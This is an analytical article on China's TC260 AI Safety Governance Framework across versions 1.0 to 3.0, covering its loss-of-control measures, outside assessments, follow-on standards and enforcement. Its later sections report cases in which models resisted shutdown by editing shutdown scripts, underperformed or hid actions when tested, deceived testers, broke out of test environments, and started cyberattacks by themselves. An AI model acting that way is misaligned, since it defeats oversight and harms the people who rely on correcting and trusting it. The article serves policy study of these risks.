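TC260 lists only one technical measure for the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable, 4.2.4 (b). Under this measure, AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety or health, should have efficient emergency controls.

This would help with some failures. If an AI system that manages part of a power grid started to behave erratically, the operator would have a prepared way to stop it. Two of the guidelines for key sectors support the measure. Under 6.3 (h), users should make sure AI operates with human authorisation and stays under human control. Under 6.3 (i), they should avoid relying on AI completely and be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident.

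All three provisions cover AI already in use in important settings, and the two guidelines put the duty on the organisation that uses it. The risk is much broader, because an AI could acquire resources and copy itself from a developer's test environment or a consumer app, neither of which is obviously in a key sector. A hospital or a ministry is also poorly placed to notice that a model it bought is seeking power. The developer has a far better chance because it can examine the model before release. Emergency controls are also limited, because switching off the original does not stop a copy on someone else's computer.

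The framework does give developers some relevant tasks, though the table doesn't connect them with this risk. In 6.1 (d), the committee asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning training methods that make an AI's behaviour fit human values, so that "value and ethical risks" stay controllable. Since TC260 files loss of control under ethics, the guideline arguably covers it. In 6.1 (h), the committee recommends testing models in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake does no outside damage. In 5.6, it calls for research on explainability to prevent harm from decisions that nobody intended an AI to make. That is very close to the problem of control, but the table lists 5.6 only under the model and algorithm risks.

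The committee does not specify what emergency controls should consist of or who may trigger them. Sheehan and Singer note that Version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers. A standards body has since issued guidelines on emergency response for AI, but according to AI Safety in China, they mention frontier risks only briefly.

Of the governance measures that TC260 matches to loss of control, registration under 5.1 is the most likely to affect a developer early, because a registered system would need protection from the design stage onwards. TC260 did not set the threshold that would determine whether registration applies to a particular model.

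## How readers judged the framework, and what was built on it

Concordia AI published one of the more careful outside analyses of Framework 1.0. The group, led by Brian Tse, covers Chinese AI policy and safety research for English-speaking readers, keeps public databases of both, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It focuses mainly on frontier risk and judged the framework mostly on how it addressed that risk.

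### Concordia AI's assessment

In autumn 2024, Concordia AI credited TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in issue 17 of AI Safety in China, but found that the framework's technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks".

Framework 1.0 has only one sentence on loss of control, but TC260 included in it four of the five "red lines" for AI that scientists had drawn up six months earlier. The description "substantial" makes more sense in light of that overlap. The red lines come from a statement produced in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists. Concordia AI's review of 2024 lists them as autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception, which is the one TC260 left out.

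The criticism is also mostly right, although two of the technical measures do mention nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by name.

The same group of scientists had just met in Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, and made a much more targeted proposal. In a statement, they called for developers of frontier AI to show their own governments that they were not crossing red lines, with evidence including test results and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Participants and signatories included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab and the Chinese startup Zhipu AI. The framework that TC260 released the next day included no comparable request to developers.

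Concordia AI was more positive about the governance measures. It singled out the calls to research explainability, track and share information about safety incidents, and cooperate internationally on safety standards.

Its review of 2024 also explains why it paid so much attention to a document with no legal force. TC260's February document focuses on domestic concerns, while the framework covers frontier risks at much greater length. But the only tests a developer had to pass were still those on domestic concerns.

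### Other readings

Chinese specialists also wrote at length about frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers four commentaries on the framework in *China Information Security*, a journal that a government cybersecurity centre oversees. A researcher from the centre highlighted the provisions on human control, value alignment and emergency response. This reading is more favourable than Concordia AI's, and probably too favourable, because the provisions on human control and emergencies mostly cover AI already in use in key sectors. Experts from Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns". They quoted the Venice statement and warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

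The other two commentaries were good forecasts. Professors at Zhejiang University wanted more on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and on embodied AI, such as robots. TC260 gave each a separate group of risks in 2026. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs TC260's secretariat, expected the framework to take effect through standards.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took a similar view, reading the framework as a declaration of China's position and a toolbox for later rules. The law firm Haynes Boone compared the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST and with the European Union's AI Act. TC260's framework is voluntary, like NIST's, while the European Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act.

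Readers also disagreed about who the framework was for. In their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0's main readers were Chinese. State media put more stress on foreign readers. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented the same version in the English pages of Science and Technology Daily.

Version 3.0 came out shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and Concordia AI titled its 23 September 2026 brief "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". But the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, because TC260 has released every version at Cybersecurity Week, held each September. The follow-up work has also been mostly domestic. Sheehan and Singer's reading seems the better one, although foreign governments can learn from the text, which TC260 also publishes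 in English.

### Labelling rules that were already on their way

Regulators seemed to start drawing on the framework almost at once. On 14 September 2024, five days after the Guangzhou forum, the CAC published draft rules on labels for AI-generated text, images, audio, video and other content. Like TC260, the CAC wanted both visible and hidden labels.

The new draft's main addition was a duty for platforms. According to AI Safety in China, they would have to regulate the spread of synthetic content, for example by adding warnings to it, whereas a 2023 watermarking standard had not required them to act. TC260 had proposed nearly the same thing in governance measure 5.2.

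The framework can't have prompted the draft, because five days is too short to write a national regulation and the draft was meant to carry out labelling requirements that already existed. The CAC also guided TC260's work on the framework, so the committee was most likely describing a rule that the CAC was already writing.

The CAC and three other government bodies issued the final labelling rules in March 2025. The rules became binding on 1 September 2025, within a year of the framework's release, but the framework had very little to do with this.

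Other work had started earlier. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua on 12 August 2024 that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. Beijing's local government set up an institute for AI safety and governance on 3 September, and Shanghai's had created a similar laboratory in July.

The party resolution of July 2024 was probably a stronger cause of what followed than the framework. It called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and Concordia AI traces two developments of February 2025 back to it. China's leaders discussed AI at a study session on public security, and the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under the National Emergency Response Plan.

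### From framework to standards

TC260's own standards draw more on the framework. In January 2025 the committee published a draft *AI Safety Standards System* listing 24 existing and future standards. Concordia AI describes the draft as progress towards implementing the framework. Some of the standards, on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, were already approved or in development. TC260 planned new ones on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, AI agents and safety guardrails.

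TC260's plan partly answered Concordia AI's criticism. For example, it proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control. But the guide was only a title in the plan, and Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

The committee went further on 22 September 2025, when it published practice guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China. The guidelines give companies and officials the common categories they need to share information about incidents usefully. Sharing seems to have moved more slowly. A year later, Tang Ning, of an association of Chinese cybersecurity companies, still described it as something that industry bodies could do, according to a state media report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

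Much of the other activity ran in parallel with the framework. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology created a separate committee for AI standards in December 2024. By March 2025, the committee had a draft plan to finish standards on subjects such as interpretability and agents within two to three years.

In the month the ministry's committee started, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary safety commitments from an industry alliance. They promised dedicated safety teams, red teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and more openness to outside oversight. A think tank under the ministry asked them for details by 15 March 2025 and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. Concordia AI compares the commitments with those that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, but does not connect them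 with TC260's framework.

The framework's more ambitious proposals did not quickly become law. China's 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, they created no new binding obligations for AI developers.

### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

TC260 released Framework 2.0 in Kunming on 15 September 2025 and Framework 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September 2026. The CAC still guided the work on the third version, which TC260 carried out with one of the CAC's technical centres, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, companies and other research bodies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

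TC260 added "derivative" risks in version 2.0. These cover wider effects on society, such as those on employment, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The committee also suggested circuit breakers, which stop a system that behaves dangerously.

Version 2.0 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. As worded in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times, and it lists out-of-control agents as a prominent risk. Version 1.0 had included human control only as a guideline for key sectors.

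TC260 also began grading risks in version 2.0, and CNR reports that version 3.0 puts more emphasis on this. The committee now grades risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, then matches the measures to the grade. This fixes one of the clearest faults of the first version, which listed risks without ranking them. But how widely a system is used is a poor guide to the risk from weapons, because a single user with a capable model could do enormous damage.

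The biggest change in version 3.0 concerns models that act against instructions. TC260 added an entry on models that behave differently from what people expect, and placed it among the inherent risks of models instead of under ethics. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. The model may also refuse a user's instructions, hide its real abilities or deceive its testers, and deception was the red line missing from version 1.0.

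This time TC260 also gives examples. Citing industry reports, the committee describes three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could keep working.
- Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment.
- Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

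The committee does not name any developer. The third example closely resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

TC260 changed its treatment of cyberattacks for the same reason. In version 1.0, the attacker was always a person using AI. TC260 now adds the case of an agent that has a legitimate task but oversteps its rules and starts an attack by itself. It warns that this could suddenly cause large cybersecurity incidents. Since there may be no criminal behind such an attack, a provider can't deal with the danger by closing a criminal's account.

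An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. It takes up nine pages in Chinese, compared with six for the whole chapter of technical measures.

The committee is franker about open models in version 3.0 than it was in 2024. It acknowledges that people may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders find them hard to check.

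Some oddities of the first version remain. TC260 still lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI without explaining which controls are acceptable. That omission matters more than it did in 2024, because by October 2026 Concordia AI was writing about new export controls on AI from China itself. The general aims still include no rule for choosing between innovation and preventing risks.

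### Influence and enforcement

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", using the same Chinese words that TC260 uses for its inherent and derivative categories. The terms may have come from the framework, or the two may only share a vocabulary. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project, records the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

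Officials and party theorists often borrow each other's phrases, so there is little basis for concluding that Xi took the idea from a standards committee. The DigiChina analysis also finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers abroad do. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cites Framework 2.0 as evidence that AI safety had risen on the government's agenda, but adds that "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it".

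The framework's enforcement has changed less than its text. Wen says in China Daily that version 3.0 is not mandatory, although regulators may use it as a benchmark for supervising AI products. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, especially if they expect an inspection.

In the same CNR report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC technical centre that helped draft version 3.0, says regular professional testing is urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. TC260 had listed the first two as risks in 2024. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. On Wang's account, China still lacks some of the tests this system would rely on.

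There is also little sign that the models have become easier to control. Concordia AI, which now tests frontier models itself, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes China's plan for a broad set of more AI safety standards, partly in response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. The reports give no timetable.
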